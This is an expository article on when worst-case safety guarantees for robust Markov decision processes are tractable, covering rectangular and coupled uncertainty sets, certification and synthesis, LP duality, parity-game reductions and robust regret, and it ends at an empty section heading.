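# When Worst-Case Safety Guarantees for Sequential Agents Become Computationally Intractable

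## What a worst-case guarantee over a set of models is

A worst-case safety guarantee for a sequential agent is a statement that the agent meets a safety threshold under every model of the world in a stated set. The agent, which may be a robot, a controller or a piece of software, acts over many steps, and each action affects the situation in which it acts next. Nobody knows the probabilities of those effects exactly, but an engineer can often write down a set of models that very probably includes the right one and seek a guarantee that covers the whole set. Whether a computer can check that guarantee in a reasonable time depends heavily on the shape of the set, above all on whether the unknown probabilities in one situation constrain those in another. Grand-Clément's lecture notes, *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2026), trace work on such models to the early 1970s and date the field's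 active period from the mid-2000s.

Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) argue in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* that AI systems should meet safety standards at least as strict as those for other technologies of comparable risk, such as aircraft, nuclear power plants and medical devices. Their proposal for "guaranteed safe AI" combines a mathematical model of the world (or a set of such models), a formal safety specification, and a verifier that produces a proof or a sound bound on the probability of a violation.

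### Models, policies and the robust value

The standard model of sequential choice is the Markov decision process, or MDP. It has a finite set of states, a finite set of actions, a rule for where the process starts, and a reward for each step. When the agent takes action a in state s, the process moves to state s′ with probability P(s, a, s′). These probabilities depend only on the current state and action. The transition kernel P is the table of these probabilities, with one distribution over next states for each state-action pair.

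A policy, written π, is a rule that says which action to take. In its most general form it can use the whole history so far and can choose at random. A stationary policy uses only the current state, and a deterministic one never randomises. A policy and a kernel together determine how likely every possible course of events is, and so they determine an average score. The usual score is the discounted return:

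R(π, P) = E[ r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + … ]

Here rₜ is the reward at step t, E is the average over all courses of events, and γ is the discount factor, a number at least 0 and less than 1 that gives later rewards less weight. One can read 1 − γ as the chance that the process ends after each step, with no reward afterward. With γ = 0.99, the process lasts 100 steps on average.

None of this is hard to compute when the kernel is known. The value of a stationary policy is the solution of a system of linear equations with one unknown per state. *On the Complexity of Robust Markov Decision Processes and Bisimulation Metrics* (Pérez, 2026) notes that the best policy can be found with a linear program, a type of optimisation problem that computers solve efficiently.

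A robust MDP keeps the states, actions and rewards but replaces the single kernel with an uncertainty set U, the set of kernels that the true world might obey. The robust value of a policy is what it earns under the worst of them:

robust value of π = min over P in U of R(π, P)

For the discounted return, such a worst kernel exists if U is closed and bounded, because a small change in the kernel makes only a small change in the return. Researchers often describe the minimum as a game in which the agent commits to a policy and an adversary, "nature", then picks the most damaging kernel. The adversary is just a way to interpret the formula. *Best-Effort Policies for Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Abate, Badings and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a drone in uncertain wind. The wind does not react to the drone's policy, so planning for the worst wind at all times can be too cautious,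 but the resulting guarantee holds whatever the wind turns out to be.

Uncertainty sets usually come from data. An engineer estimates each transition probability from observed transitions and lets U contain every kernel within a margin of error of the estimates. If this procedure captures the true kernel with 95% probability, then a policy chosen for its robust value will earn at least that value in the real world with at least 95% probability. If the true kernel lies outside U, the guarantee does not apply, however carefully it was computed.

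### Safety as a kind of reward

Many safety requirements have the form "the probability of ever reaching an unsafe state is at most ε", which fits the same scheme. The process receives a reward of −1 when it first enters an unsafe state, then moves to a dead end. All other rewards are zero, and there is no discounting (γ = 1). The total reward is then −1 if an accident occurs and 0 otherwise, so R(π, P) is minus the probability of an accident. The requirement holds under every kernel in U exactly when the robust value is at least −ε. *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Suilen, Badings and colleagues, 2024), a survey that joins the AI and formal-verification literatures, describes an equivalent method without rewards, which fixes the value of the target states at 1 and works backwards to find the probability of reaching them from every other state.

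Dropping the discount matters because a bound on the discounted risk can be far below the risk of ever reaching an unsafe state. An agent that runs a 1% risk of an accident at every step, forever, will eventually have one with probability 1. With a discount factor of 0.9, the same formula gives about 9%, because it then measures the chance of an accident before the process ends, if the process has a 10% chance of ending after each step.

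In the undiscounted version, there may also be no single kernel that attains the worst case. Suppose a process leaves its first state for an unsafe one with probability p and for a safe one with probability p², and otherwise stays put, where p can be anything from 0 to 1/2. For any p above zero, the eventual risk is p/(p + p²) = 1/(1 + p), which approaches 1 as p shrinks. At p = 0 the process never moves, so the risk is 0. No kernel reaches a risk of 1, so "minimum" has to mean the limit that the values approach (written inf). This doesn't affect the safety question, because every kernel keeps the risk at or below ε exactly when the limiting worst case does.

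### Certification and synthesis

Certification, also called robust policy evaluation, means checking whether an existing policy π has R(π, P) of at least a threshold c for every P in U. Synthesis means determining whether any policy reaches the threshold for every P in U, and trying to find one. Pérez studies synthesis in this yes-or-no form. This form loses little compared with asking for a number, because repeating the question with different thresholds narrows down the best achievable value.

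A company that has trained an agent and wants to deploy it needs certification. The policy is fixed, so only the transition kernel can vary. Synthesis also requires a search over policies. With two actions in each of 100 states, there are 2¹⁰⁰ stationary deterministic policies, or about 10³⁰, which is too many to check one at a time even with a very fast certifier.

A certification method is sound if it never certifies a policy that fails under some kernel in the set, and complete if it certifies every policy that meets the threshold under all of them. Neither property is useful alone, since a method that rejects every policy is sound and one that approves every policy is complete. A sound but incomplete method may reject a safe agent, whereas an unsound method can approve a dangerous one.

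Testing is a familiar example of an unsound method. Suppose an engineer draws a thousand kernels from U, computes a policy's value under each, and approves the policy if no value falls below the threshold. Every safe policy passes, but so does any unsafe policy whose bad kernels were not in the sample. Dalrymple and colleagues make the same complaint about red-teaming, in which testers try to provoke unsafe behaviour. It finds real failures, but it can miss serious ones and gives no quantified guarantee. They point out that ChatGPT went through months of detailed evaluation, yet users got around its safety precautions within a day of its release.

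### What "intractable" means

Complexity theory sorts yes-or-no questions by how the resources a computer needs to answer them grow with the size of the input. The class P (unrelated to the kernel P) contains the questions that some algorithm answers in polynomial time, meaning that the running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the input's length, such as its square or cube. "Tractable" usually means "in P".

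The class NP contains the questions for which every "yes" has a short proof that a computer can check in polynomial time. The complexity theorist Lance Fortnow gives the example of whether Facebook contains 300 users who are all friends with each other, in his blog post *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (Computational Complexity, 2026). No known method finds such a group much faster than trying every group of 300. If someone names the 300 people, though, a computer can quickly check all 44,850 pairs. The class coNP contains the questions for which every "no" has such a proof. One example is whether Facebook is free of such groups, since a single group proves that the answer is "no".

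PSPACE is the class of problems that a computer can decide with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. It includes NP and coNP, because a machine can try every candidate proof in turn and reuse the same memory. It also includes puzzles such as Sokoban, in which a player pushes boxes around a warehouse.

The remaining tool is the first-order theory of the real numbers. Its sentences combine addition, multiplication and comparison of real numbers with "and", "or", "not", "for every" and "there exists". For example, "There exists an x with x · x = 2" is a true sentence of this theory, although x cannot be a fraction. *The Existential Theory of the Reals as a Complexity Class* (Schaefer, Cardinal and Miltzow, 2024) surveys the questions that reduce to sentences with only "there exists" in front. These questions form the class ∃ℝ, which contains NP and lies inside PSPACE. Its exact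 position between the two is an open problem.

Worst-case guarantees can be written almost directly in this language, with the unknown probabilities as real variables. Certification becomes "for every kernel in U, the value is at least c", and synthesis becomes "there exists a policy such that, for every kernel in U, the value is at least c". A computer needs only polynomial memory to decide sentences with a fixed number of switches between "there exists" and "for every". Both questions are therefore in PSPACE for stationary policies and uncertainty sets described by polynomial inequalities, even when those sets have an awkward shape. This upper bound on the difficulty is high, since the known methods can take exponential time.

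Because certification covers every kernel in U, proving that a policy is dangerous can be easier than proving that it is safe. One bad kernel is enough to prove danger, since anyone can check that it belongs to U, solve the linear equations and see that the value falls short. A proof of safety has to cover every kernel in the set, usually infinitely many, and there may be no short way to do that unless the set has some helpful structure. The question of whether Facebook is free of 300-person cliques has the same asymmetry.

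However, a bad kernel is a short proof only if it can be written down briefly, and its entries are real numbers. Exact solutions of robust MDPs can be irrational even when the inputs are whole numbers or simple fractions. In one of Grand-Clément's examples, with two states and a discount factor of 1/2, the best stationary policy takes one of its actions with probability √3 − 1. Rounding may not help, because the number of digits needed can be enormous. Schaefer and colleagues report that nobody has found natural short proofs for the hardest problems in ∃ℝ, and they consider it unlikely, but not ruled out, that ∃ℝ equals NP.

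A problem is NP-hard if a fast algorithm for it would yield a fast algorithm for every problem in NP. Adapting an earlier argument, Grand-Clément proves that for general convex uncertainty sets, it is NP-hard to decide whether the worst-case return of a single fixed policy is at or below a given threshold. A fast algorithm for certifying that the return stays above the threshold under every kernel would also solve this problem, because the two questions have opposite answers. Most researchers doubt that such an algorithm exists. Whether P equals NP is still open, and Fortnow expects that neither humans nor machines will prove that they differ in his lifetime.

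The common description of NP-hardness as "takes exponential time" is now out of date. In October 2026 OpenAI disproved the exponential-time hypothesis, a conjecture about 3-SAT, the standard NP-complete problem of satisfying a logical formula. Fortnow explains in Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) that the new algorithm's running time grows more slowly than 2 to the power cn for every positive constant c, where n is the number of variables. It still grows faster than any polynomial. The algorithm also doesn't help in practice. Szeider calculates in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that it amounts to exhaustive search on every input with fewer than 2¹³¹⁰⁷¹ variables and clauses, which covers anything that could fit in a computer's memory.

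More important for safety, NP-hardness is a property of a whole class of problems. If P ≠ NP, no method can be sound, complete and fast on every input in the class, but it may still be possible to certify a particular robot in a particular warehouse. Fortnow makes the same point about logic, where solvers could work well on the formulas people care about even if P ≠ NP.

### Three kinds of uncertainty set

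A small example shows why the shape of the set matters. An agent starts in one of two states, left or right, with equal probability. Its policy leads to an accident with probability p from the left state and 1 − p from the right, where p is unknown and may lie anywhere from 0 to 1. The total risk is ½p + ½(1 − p) = ½, whatever p is. If an analyst records only that each of the two accident probabilities lies between 0 and 1, and not that they add up to 1, then both are 1 in the worst case and the total risk is 1. With a limit of 0.6 on the total risk, the policy passes under the first analysis but fails under the second.

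If the left risk is plotted against the right risk, the true uncertainty set is a diagonal line, and the analyst's set is the entire square around it. A set is rectangular if it is a product of separate pieces, so that a choice in one piece does not restrict the choices in the others. It is non-rectangular, or coupled, if the probabilities at different states are linked. The square is the rectangular hull of the diagonal, the smallest rectangular set that contains it. Coupling is common in physical systems, where the same wind or level of friction affects the agent in many states.

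Rectangularity has a weaker form, s-rectangularity, and a stronger form, (s,a)-rectangularity, which differ only when a state has at least two actions. Suppose action a has the risks above, p on the left and 1 − p on the right, and action b has the opposite risks, 1 − p on the left and p on the right. In the coupled set, a single p determines all four risks. In an s-rectangular set, each state has its own parameter, p₁ on the left and p₂ on the right, but the two actions within a state stay linked, so if a has risk p₁ on the left, b has risk 1 − p₁ there. In an (s,a)-rectangular set, all four risks vary independently. The worst-case risks of two simple policies are as follows.

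| Uncertainty set | Always take a | Toss a fair coin between a and b |
|---|---|---|
| Coupled | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| s-rectangular | 1 | 1/2 |
| (s,a)-rectangular | 1 | 1 |

The coin helps in the s-rectangular case because it makes the risk ½p₁ + ½(1 − p₁) = ½, whatever p₁ is. This works only if nature fixes the kernel before the coin lands. Suilen and colleagues stress that this assumption often goes unstated and that it changes the answer. If nature could see the chosen action first, it would make that action the dangerous one, and the risk would be 1 again.

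Coupling helps a policy only when a change in p that raises its risk in one state lowers its risk in the other. An agent that takes a on the left and b on the right faces risk p in both states, so its worst case in the coupled set is still 1.

Each set in the table contains the one above it, so the worst-case risk can only stay the same or rise from one row to the next. Certifying a policy against a larger set than necessary is therefore sound, but it can be incomplete, because it may reject a policy that is safe over the smaller set, as "always take a" shows. The larger sets are useful because they make the computation easier. When states are independent, the worst distribution can be found at each state separately, and the robust Bellman equation, the standard tool for such problems, relies on this. In the coupled set, the value of p that does most harm on the left does least harm on the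 right, so finding the worst case means considering the whole kernel at once. This takes a line of algebra with two states and one parameter, but the NP-hard cases come from the many such trade-offs that arise with hundreds of states and dozens of shared parameters.

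## Uncertainty that is independent across states

When the uncertainty set is (s,a)-rectangular, nature can pick the worst distribution for each state-action pair separately and combine these choices in one kernel. Dynamic programming, the standard method for MDPs, can then compute the worst case by working out the value of each state from the values of the states that can follow it. Garud Iyengar published this robust version in 2005, as did Arnab Nilim and Laurent El Ghaoui. Certifying a fixed policy then takes polynomial time. Finding the best policy also takes polynomial time if the discount factor is fixed, but nobody has found a polynomial-time method that works for every discount factor.

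### The robust Bellman equation

In an ordinary MDP, let V(s) be the best value that any policy can achieve from state s, and let r(s, a) be the expected reward for taking action a there. These values satisfy the Bellman equation, in which the sum runs over all next states s′:

V(s) = max over a of [ r(s, a) + γ Σ P(s, a, s′) V(s′) ]

The robust version inserts a minimum over U(s, a), the set of distributions that the pair (s, a) might have:

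V(s) = max over a of [ r(s, a) + γ · min over u in U(s, a) of Σ u(s′) V(s′) ]

The right-hand side defines the robust Bellman operator, which maps any estimate of the values to a new estimate. Each minimisation in the operator involves only one state-action pair, whereas the robust value was originally defined as a minimum over entire kernels.

To see why the small problems add up to the large one, take a policy π that picks one action π(s) in each state, and let v solve the robust equation with that action in place of the maximum. For any kernel P in U, the minimum is no larger than the average under P, so

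v(s) ≤ r(s, π(s)) + γ Σ P(s, π(s), s′) v(s′)

Repeatedly substituting this inequality into its own right-hand side adds the rewards of successive steps, while the leftover term shrinks with each new factor of γ. In the limit the right-hand side is the value of π under P, so v is a lower bound on the policy's value under every kernel in the set. The bound is exact because the minimising distributions at each state can be combined into a single kernel, under which the inequality becomes an equality and the policy's value is v. Changing the distributions from step to step would not lower this value further.

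Only the assembly step uses rectangularity, to ensure that the assembled kernel belongs to U. If the uncertainty is coupled across states, the assembled kernel may lie outside U. In that case, v is still a valid guarantee but may be too pessimistic.

The equation has exactly one solution, and applying the operator repeatedly from any starting guess converges to it. This procedure is called robust value iteration. To see why it works, suppose two guesses V and W differ by at most d at every state. Their averages under any distribution u also differ by at most d. So do their minima over U(s, a), since both are taken over the same set, and the maxima over actions. The factor γ then reduces this bound to γd. An operator that shrinks distances in this way is called a contraction, a property that Pérez credits to Iyengar's paper.

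Take a delivery robot that is either working or damaged, with γ = 0.9. A working robot can drive fast, which earns 10 per step and damages it with a probability between 0.2 and 0.5, or slowly, which earns 8 and damages it with a probability between 0 and 0.1. A damaged robot earns nothing, and each step repairs it with a probability between 0.5 and 1. Start with a guess of 0 for both states. In the first round only the immediate rewards count, so driving fast looks best and the new values are 10 for working and 0 for damaged. In the second round nature has something to take away, and it chooses the highest damage probabilities and the lowest repair probability:

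- fast: 10 + 0.9 × (0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 0) = 14.5
- slow: 8 + 0.9 × (0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 0) = 16.1
- damaged: 0.9 × (0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 0) = 4.5

| Round | Working | Damaged | Best action when working |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | 0 | |
| 1 | 10 | 0 | fast |
| 2 | 16.1 | 4.5 | slow |
| Limit | 68.75 | 56.25 | slow |

Because the rewards are never negative, the values rise towards the limit from below, so stopping early still gives a valid lower bound on what the best policy guarantees. That bound may be loose, as in the second round.

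The number of rounds value iteration needs depends on the discount factor γ. Shrinking the initial error by a factor of a million takes about 131 rounds with γ = 0.9, about 1,375 with γ = 0.99 and about 13,800 with γ = 0.999. A discount factor of 0.999999999 has only nine decimal digits but requires nearly 14 billion rounds. Value iteration therefore takes polynomial time only if the discount factor is fixed in advance, and even then it gives an approximate answer.

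### Certification as one linear program

For a fixed policy, a linear program gives the exact answer, whatever the discount factor. Such a program maximises a linear expression subject to linear inequalities. Here the unknowns are the values v(s), and the program maximises v at the starting state subject to

v(s) ≤ r(s, π(s)) + γ Σ u(s′) v(s′), for every state s and every u in U(s, π(s))

By the substitution argument above, any v that satisfies these inequalities is at most the policy's robust value, and the robust value itself satisfies them. The maximum is therefore the robust value.

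U(s, π(s)) usually contains infinitely many distributions, each with its own inequality, so the inequalities cannot be checked one by one. Suppose the set is a polytope, a bounded region defined by finitely many linear inequalities. A linear expression always reaches its minimum over a polytope at a corner, so checking the corners would be enough, but there may be too many of them. If an action has 20 possible next states and none can have a probability above 0.1, the polytope has 184,756 corners, one for each way to choose ten states that get 0.1 each. With 100 next states and a limit of 0.02, it has about 10²⁹.

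Linear programming duality gets around this. Consider an action with three possible next states, worth 10, 4 and 0, where each probability must lie between 0.2 and 0.6. The worst distribution gives 0.6 to the worthless state and 0.2 to each of the others, for an average of 2.8. One line of algebra proves that no permitted distribution does worse:

10u₁ + 4u₂ + 0u₃ = 4(u₁ + u₂ + u₃) + 6u₁ − 4u₃ ≥ 4 × 1 + 6 × 0.2 − 4 × 0.6 = 2.8

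The proof multiplies three of the set's own constraints by 4, 6 and 4 and adds them up. These are the requirement that the probabilities sum to 1, the lower limit on u₁ and the upper limit on u₃. In general, write the polytope as all u with Du ≤ b, where D is a matrix and b a vector. Let w be a vector of non-negative multipliers, one for each inequality, with Dᵀw = −v. Then every u in the polytope satisfies

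v · u = −w · (Du) ≥ −w · b

so w proves that the average is at least −b · w. The duality theorem guarantees that the best multipliers make this bound exact:

min over u with Du ≤ b of v · u = max over w ≥ 0 with Dᵀw = −v of (−b · w)

The inner minimum has become a maximum, which can be merged into the outer program. The value v(s) is at most r + γ times a maximum exactly when some choice of multipliers makes it so, and the program can search for those multipliers along with the values. The result is an ordinary linear program:

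maximise v(s₀)
subject to, for every state s: v(s) ≤ r(s, π(s)) − γ b · w, Dᵀw = −v and w ≥ 0

Here s₀ is the starting state, and each state has its own D, b and w. If each state's polytope has at most m inequalities, the program has at most m + 1 unknowns per state. Pérez and Marnix Suilen use this construction to prove that certification is in P for all (s,a)-rectangular polytopes given by inequalities. Taolue Chen, Tingting Han and Marta Kwiatkowska had shown the same in 2013 for probabilities that lie in intervals.

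The solution is also a short proof of safety that covers infinitely many kernels. It consists of one value per state and a list of multipliers, and anyone can check it by substituting the numbers, without trusting the solver that found them.

Some common uncertainty sets need rewriting before this works. One such set limits the sum of the absolute differences between a distribution's entries and their estimates. The obvious description has one inequality for every pattern of plus and minus signs, which means 2¹⁰⁰ inequalities for 100 states. Adding one auxiliary variable per state for the size of that state's change reduces this to a few inequalities per state.

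Undiscounted safety requirements, such as a limit on the probability of ever reaching an unsafe state, need an extra condition. Pérez and Suilen state that their certification result extends to reachability if every kernel in the set allows the same transitions, so that no transition has zero probability in one kernel and positive probability in another. The earlier process with exit probabilities p and p² breaks this condition because p can be 0. Pérez and Suilen leave open whether the problem is harder without the condition.

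### Finding the best policy

Synthesis must also search over policies, but it only needs to consider deterministic stationary ones. Nature can choose a separate worst distribution for each action, so an agent that randomises gets the average of its actions' worst-case values, and at least one of those actions has a worst-case value no lower than that average.

A table with one action per state is therefore a short proof of a "yes", and the linear program can check it. Pérez and Suilen use this to show that synthesis is in NP. The robust Bellman equation also implies short proofs of "no", although their paper does not include this step. Such a proof consists of one corner of the polytope for each state-action pair, chosen where the minimum occurs in the equation's solution. Under the kernel made of these corners, the robust equation becomes an ordinary Bellman equation with the same solution.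 No policy can then beat the robust optimum even against this kernel alone, and solving one ordinary MDP is enough to check this. Synthesis is therefore also in coNP, so it cannot be NP-hard unless NP = coNP, which most complexity theorists doubt. The worst-case problem for general convex sets, by contrast, is NP-hard even for a fixed policy.

Policy iteration finds the best policy by repeatedly improving the current one. Each round certifies the current policy with the linear program, uses the resulting values to work out each action's worst case, and switches to the best action in every state. The algorithm stops when no switch helps. In the robot example, a policy of driving fast has a robust value of 55 when working and 45 when damaged. Driving slowly for one step would be worth 8 + 0.9 × (0.9 × 55 + 0.1 × 45) = 56.6, so the algorithm switches to slow. The new policy has values of 68.75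 and 56.25. One fast step would now be worth only 66.25, so the algorithm stops after a single switch with the exact answer.

Pérez and Suilen prove that a version of this algorithm needs at most about

|S|²(|A| − 1)/(1 − γ) × log(|S|²/(1 − γ))

rounds, where |S| is the number of states and |A| the number of actions. Each round solves linear programs of polynomial size, so the total time is polynomial for any fixed γ. The bound is very loose. With 100 states, two actions and γ = 0.9, it allows more than a million rounds.

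In the experiments, policy iteration took six to eight rounds. The task was to compute a bisimulation metric, which measures how differently two states of an MDP behave, for a game in which a character crosses a frozen lake with holes in it. The metric for a 5 × 5 map is the robust value of an MDP with 625 states, one for each pair of squares. Policy iteration found it in 15 seconds, while value iteration took 333 seconds and 143 rounds to come within a millionth of the answer. On a 10 × 10 map, which gives 10,000 states, the times were about six and a half minutes and 88 minutes. Neither method finished on a 20 × 20 map, which gives 160,000 states. Policy iteration ran out of memory on its first linear program, and value iteration reached the two-hour limit.

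### When the actions in a state are linked

In an s-rectangular set, the agent can gain by randomising, as in the earlier example of tossing a coin to choose between two risky actions. The best probabilities are not always as simple as one half.

Take a machine with only two states, running and stopped. Let γ = 1/2, and let p be an unknown number between 0 and 1. A stopped machine stays stopped and earns nothing. A running machine has two modes:

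- Mode a earns 1 at every step, and the machine keeps running with probability p.
- Mode b keeps the machine running with probability 1 − p and earns 1 only if it does keep running.

If the agent always uses mode a, nature sets p = 0, and the machine earns 1 and stops. If the agent always uses mode b, nature sets p = 1, and the machine stops without earning anything. Suppose instead that the agent picks mode a with probability x at each step. The value v of the running machine satisfies

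v = x + (1 − x)(1 − p) + ½v[xp + (1 − x)(1 − p)]

Solving for v gives a ratio of two linear functions of p with a positive denominator. Such a ratio only rises or only falls as p grows, so the worst case is at p = 0 or p = 1. At p = 1 the value is 2x/(2 − x), which increases with x, and at p = 0 it is 2/(1 + x), which decreases. The best x makes them equal:

x(1 + x) = 2 − x, so x² + 2x − 2 = 0 and x = √3 − 1 ≈ 0.732

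The guaranteed value is 2/√3 ≈ 1.155, compared with 1 for the better of the two modes used alone. As in Grand-Clément's example, the optimal probability is irrational.

Randomisation also has a practical drawback. Grand-Clément points out that leaving part of a decision to a random number generator would be hard to justify to practitioners in settings such as healthcare, where the actions are treatments for patients.

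Certification is no harder than before, because once the agent's probabilities are fixed, a state's expected value is still linear in nature's choice, and the same duality step turns the worst case into a linear program. In synthesis, the agent's probabilities are also unknown, so the constraints contain products of policy, kernel and value. Value iteration still approximates the optimum, but we cannot rely on guessing a policy and checking it to get an exact answer, because the policy may take infinitely many digits to write down.

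Pérez and Suilen instead translate synthesis into a sentence about real numbers. For the machine, with a threshold c, the sentence is:

There exist x and v, with 0 ≤ x ≤ 1 and v ≥ c, such that v ≤ x + (1 − x)(1 − p) + ½v[xp + (1 − x)(1 − p)] for every p with 0 ≤ p ≤ 1.

The formula is true for c = 1.15 and false for c = 1.16. The general version has a variable for each state's value, each probability in the policy and each entry of the kernel. It still has only one switch from "there exist" to "for every", which puts synthesis over s-rectangular polytopes in PSPACE.

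### The lower bound from parity games

The lower bound for the (s,a)-rectangular case comes from parity games. In a parity game, two players, Alice and Bob, take turns moving along the arrows of a graph whose vertices are labelled with whole numbers. The game never ends, and Alice wins if the largest number they visit infinitely often is even. Determining who wins is equivalent to checking a system against a formula of the μ-calculus, a logic for describing how programs behave. The problem is in both NP and coNP, but after decades of work no polynomial-time algorithm is known. The best advance came in 2017, when Cristian Calude, Sanjay Jain and three colleagues found a quasipolynomial algorithm, as *Favorite Theorems* (2024) recounts. "Quasipolynomial" means that the exponent may grow slowly with the size of the input, as in n raised to the power log₂ n. For n = 1,000 this is about 10³⁰,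 which is far less than 2¹⁰⁰⁰ but still too many steps to run in practice.

A fast exact algorithm for (s,a)-rectangular synthesis would solve parity games, by a translation in three steps:

1. Replace each number d with the reward (−n)ᵈ, where n is the number of vertices. Even numbers become gains for Alice and odd numbers losses, and the largest number on a cycle outweighs all the smaller ones together. Alice now wins if she can keep her average reward above zero. This is a mean-payoff game.
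2. Replace the long-run average with a discounted sum whose γ is close enough to 1 that the early moves hardly matter.
3. Let the agent play for Alice and nature for Bob. After the agent takes action a in state s, let U(s, a) contain every distribution over the positions that Bob could move to.

The corners of U(s, a) are the distributions that put all the probability on one position, and each one corresponds to one of Bob's moves. A worst case for the agent always occurs at a corner, so the robust value equals the value of the game. The set is (s,a)-rectangular because Bob's options after one action do not restrict his options after another.

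Policy iteration is fast for a fixed discount factor, but this does not give a fast algorithm for parity games, because the rewards in step 1 are huge and step 2 needs a γ so close to 1 that 1/(1 − γ) is exponentially large. Zwick and Paterson's *The complexity of mean payoff games on graphs* shows that deciding mean payoff games is in both NP and coNP, but its algorithm has a similar limitation. It takes time polynomial in the magnitude of the rewards, which can be exponential in the number of digits needed to write them.

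The lower bound applies only to synthesis. Certifying a fixed policy translates to fixing Alice's moves and checking whether Bob can beat them, which is easy.

### New results on games, real sentences and linear programs

Three results that OpenAI published in late 2026 change what is known about these problems. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that on 6 October OpenAI released hundreds of AI-written preprints on open problems, which took an average of about three hours of ordinary ChatGPT Pro computation per result. *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026), a catalogue of the results in theoretical computer science and related fields, includes quasipolynomial algorithms for mean-payoff, stochastic and parity games, and a proof that exists-forall sentences about the real numbers are in the counting hierarchy. A strongly polynomial algorithm for linear programming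 followed in November. None of these results is specifically about robust MDPs, so the consequences below are inferences.

A quasipolynomial algorithm already existed for parity games, but its methods had not carried over to mean-payoff games. Stochastic games, in which some moves are random, most closely resemble robust MDPs. If the input lists the corners of each polytope, each corner can become a move for nature, and the discount can become a chance that the game stops after each step. A robust MDP of this kind is a stochastic game of about the same size, so the new algorithm should solve it in quasipolynomial time for every discount factor.

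However, engineers usually describe uncertainty sets by inequalities, and the same argument can then fail. The polytope with 100 next states and a limit of 0.02 on each can be described with a few hundred numbers, but it would give nature about 10²⁹ moves, one for each corner. The argument still works if every action has only a few possible next states, say three at most, because the number of corners is then polynomial in the number of inequalities. Extending the bound to all polytopes given by inequalities would require a more compact translation into games or an algorithm that generates nature's moves as needed.

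The sentence that Pérez and Suilen construct for s-rectangular synthesis has the exists-forall form, so the result on real sentences improves their PSPACE bound to the counting hierarchy. The counting hierarchy is a family of complexity classes that starts with P and adds, at each level, the ability to determine whether more than half of an exponentially large collection of candidates pass a test. It contains NP and coNP and lies inside PSPACE. The improved bound makes it unlikely that s-rectangular synthesis is among the hardest problems in PSPACE, but it does not provide a practical algorithm.

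Computers could already solve linear programs in polynomial time, but Huiberts explains in *The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved! And strongly poly LP!* that the bound was only weakly polynomial. In the ellipsoid method, the first polynomial-time algorithm for linear programming, the number of arithmetic operations grows with the number of digits in the input. In a strongly polynomial algorithm, the limit on the number of operations depends only on the number of variables and inequalities.

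Certification over (s,a)-rectangular polytopes is a single linear program, so it can now be solved in strongly polynomial time for every discount factor. For synthesis, Pérez and Suilen had observed that robust policy iteration would run in strongly polynomial time for a fixed discount factor if its linear programs could be solved in strongly polynomial time. Earlier in 2026, Ali Asadi and colleagues had proved that robust policy iteration achieves this bound for uncertainty sets that limit the largest change to any single probability. The new algorithm should extend their result to all (s,a)-rectangular polytopes.

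An ordinary MDP is a single linear program, so the new algorithm solves it in strongly polynomial time whatever the discount factor γ is. The algorithm does not remove the dependence on γ for robust synthesis, which is not a single linear program. An ordinary MDP needs only inequalities that push each value up to that of the best action, and certification needs only inequalities that hold each value down to nature's worst distribution. Synthesis needs both at once, and the combination is no longer linear.

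### Why regret is harder

The worst kernel in a set may be so bad that no policy does well under it, and a policy chosen for its robust value then protects mainly against that case. Engelen, Junges and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Policy Portfolios for Robust Markov Decision Processes*, study an alternative goal, robust regret. The regret of a policy under a kernel is the gap between its value and that of the best policy for that kernel, and the robust regret is the largest such gap over the whole set:

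regret of π = max over P in U of [ max over π′ of R(π′, P) − R(π, P) ]

For example, suppose an actuator's slip level p is an unknown number between 0 and 1. The agent chooses a calibration c from 0, 1/8, 2/8 and so on up to 1, and succeeds with probability 1 − (p − c)². Choosing c = 1/2 gives the smallest robust regret, 1/4, which occurs when p is 0 or 1. Low regret does not by itself show that a policy is safe, because a dangerous policy has zero regret under a kernel that makes every policy equally dangerous.

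Rectangularity makes the robust value easy to compute, but not the regret. Regret compares two policies under the same kernel, and the worst-case kernel maximizes the difference between their values. If the policies never use the same uncertain state-action pair, one value can be maximized and the other minimized separately, and the comparison takes polynomial time. If they share such pairs, the transition probabilities there affect both values, which reintroduces the trade-offs that rectangularity removes from the robust value problem.

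Engelen and colleagues use these trade-offs to encode a logic problem. They start from a formula made of clauses, each with three literals (a variable or its negation), and ask whether some assignment of true and false satisfies every clause. Nature sets a separate copy of a variable for each place where it occurs, so the copies can differ. One policy visits the clauses and scores 1 if the copies in every clause make at least one of its literals true. Another picks a variable at random and checks whether its copies match, so its score is the fraction of variables whose copies all match. Engelen and colleagues set the rewards so that the gap between the two policies' values is the sum of these scores. Nature can reach a gap of 2 only if the formula has a solution, because all copies of each variable must match and every clause must be satisfied. Otherwise the gap is at most 2 − 1/n, where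 n is the number of variables. A fast way to certify that the gap stays below 2 could therefore also be used to identify formulas with no solution, which is a coNP-hard problem. Mohammad Ghavamzadeh, Marek Petrik and Yinlam Chow had stated coNP-hardness for regret in 2016, but their proof covered only a restricted class of policies.

Cycles add a numerical difficulty. In a small example with γ = 1/2, an uncertain action leads to a state c with probability x and to a state worth 2 otherwise. One policy returns from c to the start, while the other gets nothing from c. Their values are (1 − x)/(1 − x/4) and 1 − x, so the gap between them is x(1 − x)/(4 − x). The gap is zero at x = 0 and x = 1 and reaches its maximum of 7 − 4√3 ≈ 0.072 at x = 4 − 2√3 ≈ 0.54, so checking only the corners of the uncertainty set would miss it. Larger examples produce sums of many square roots, and nobody knows a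 polynomial-time method for deciding whether such a sum exceeds a given whole number, because the two can be extremely close.

As a result, certifying a single policy's regret is coNP-hard, even for (s,a)-rectangular sets. Deciding whether some policy keeps its regret below a threshold is both NP-hard and coNP-hard. Unless NP = coNP, neither a "yes" nor a "no" answer to that question has a short proof in general, although both do when the question is about robust value over the same sets.

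## Parameters shared between states

Regret is hard to certify because two policies face the same unknown probabilities. The same difficulty arises in certifying the robust value of a single policy when states share a parameter, because the transition probabilities in one state restrict those possible in others. Over a general convex polytope of transition kernels, certification is NP-hard even if the agent has no decisions to make. Even one shared parameter can make dynamic programming give a wrong answer.

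### Where shared parameters come from

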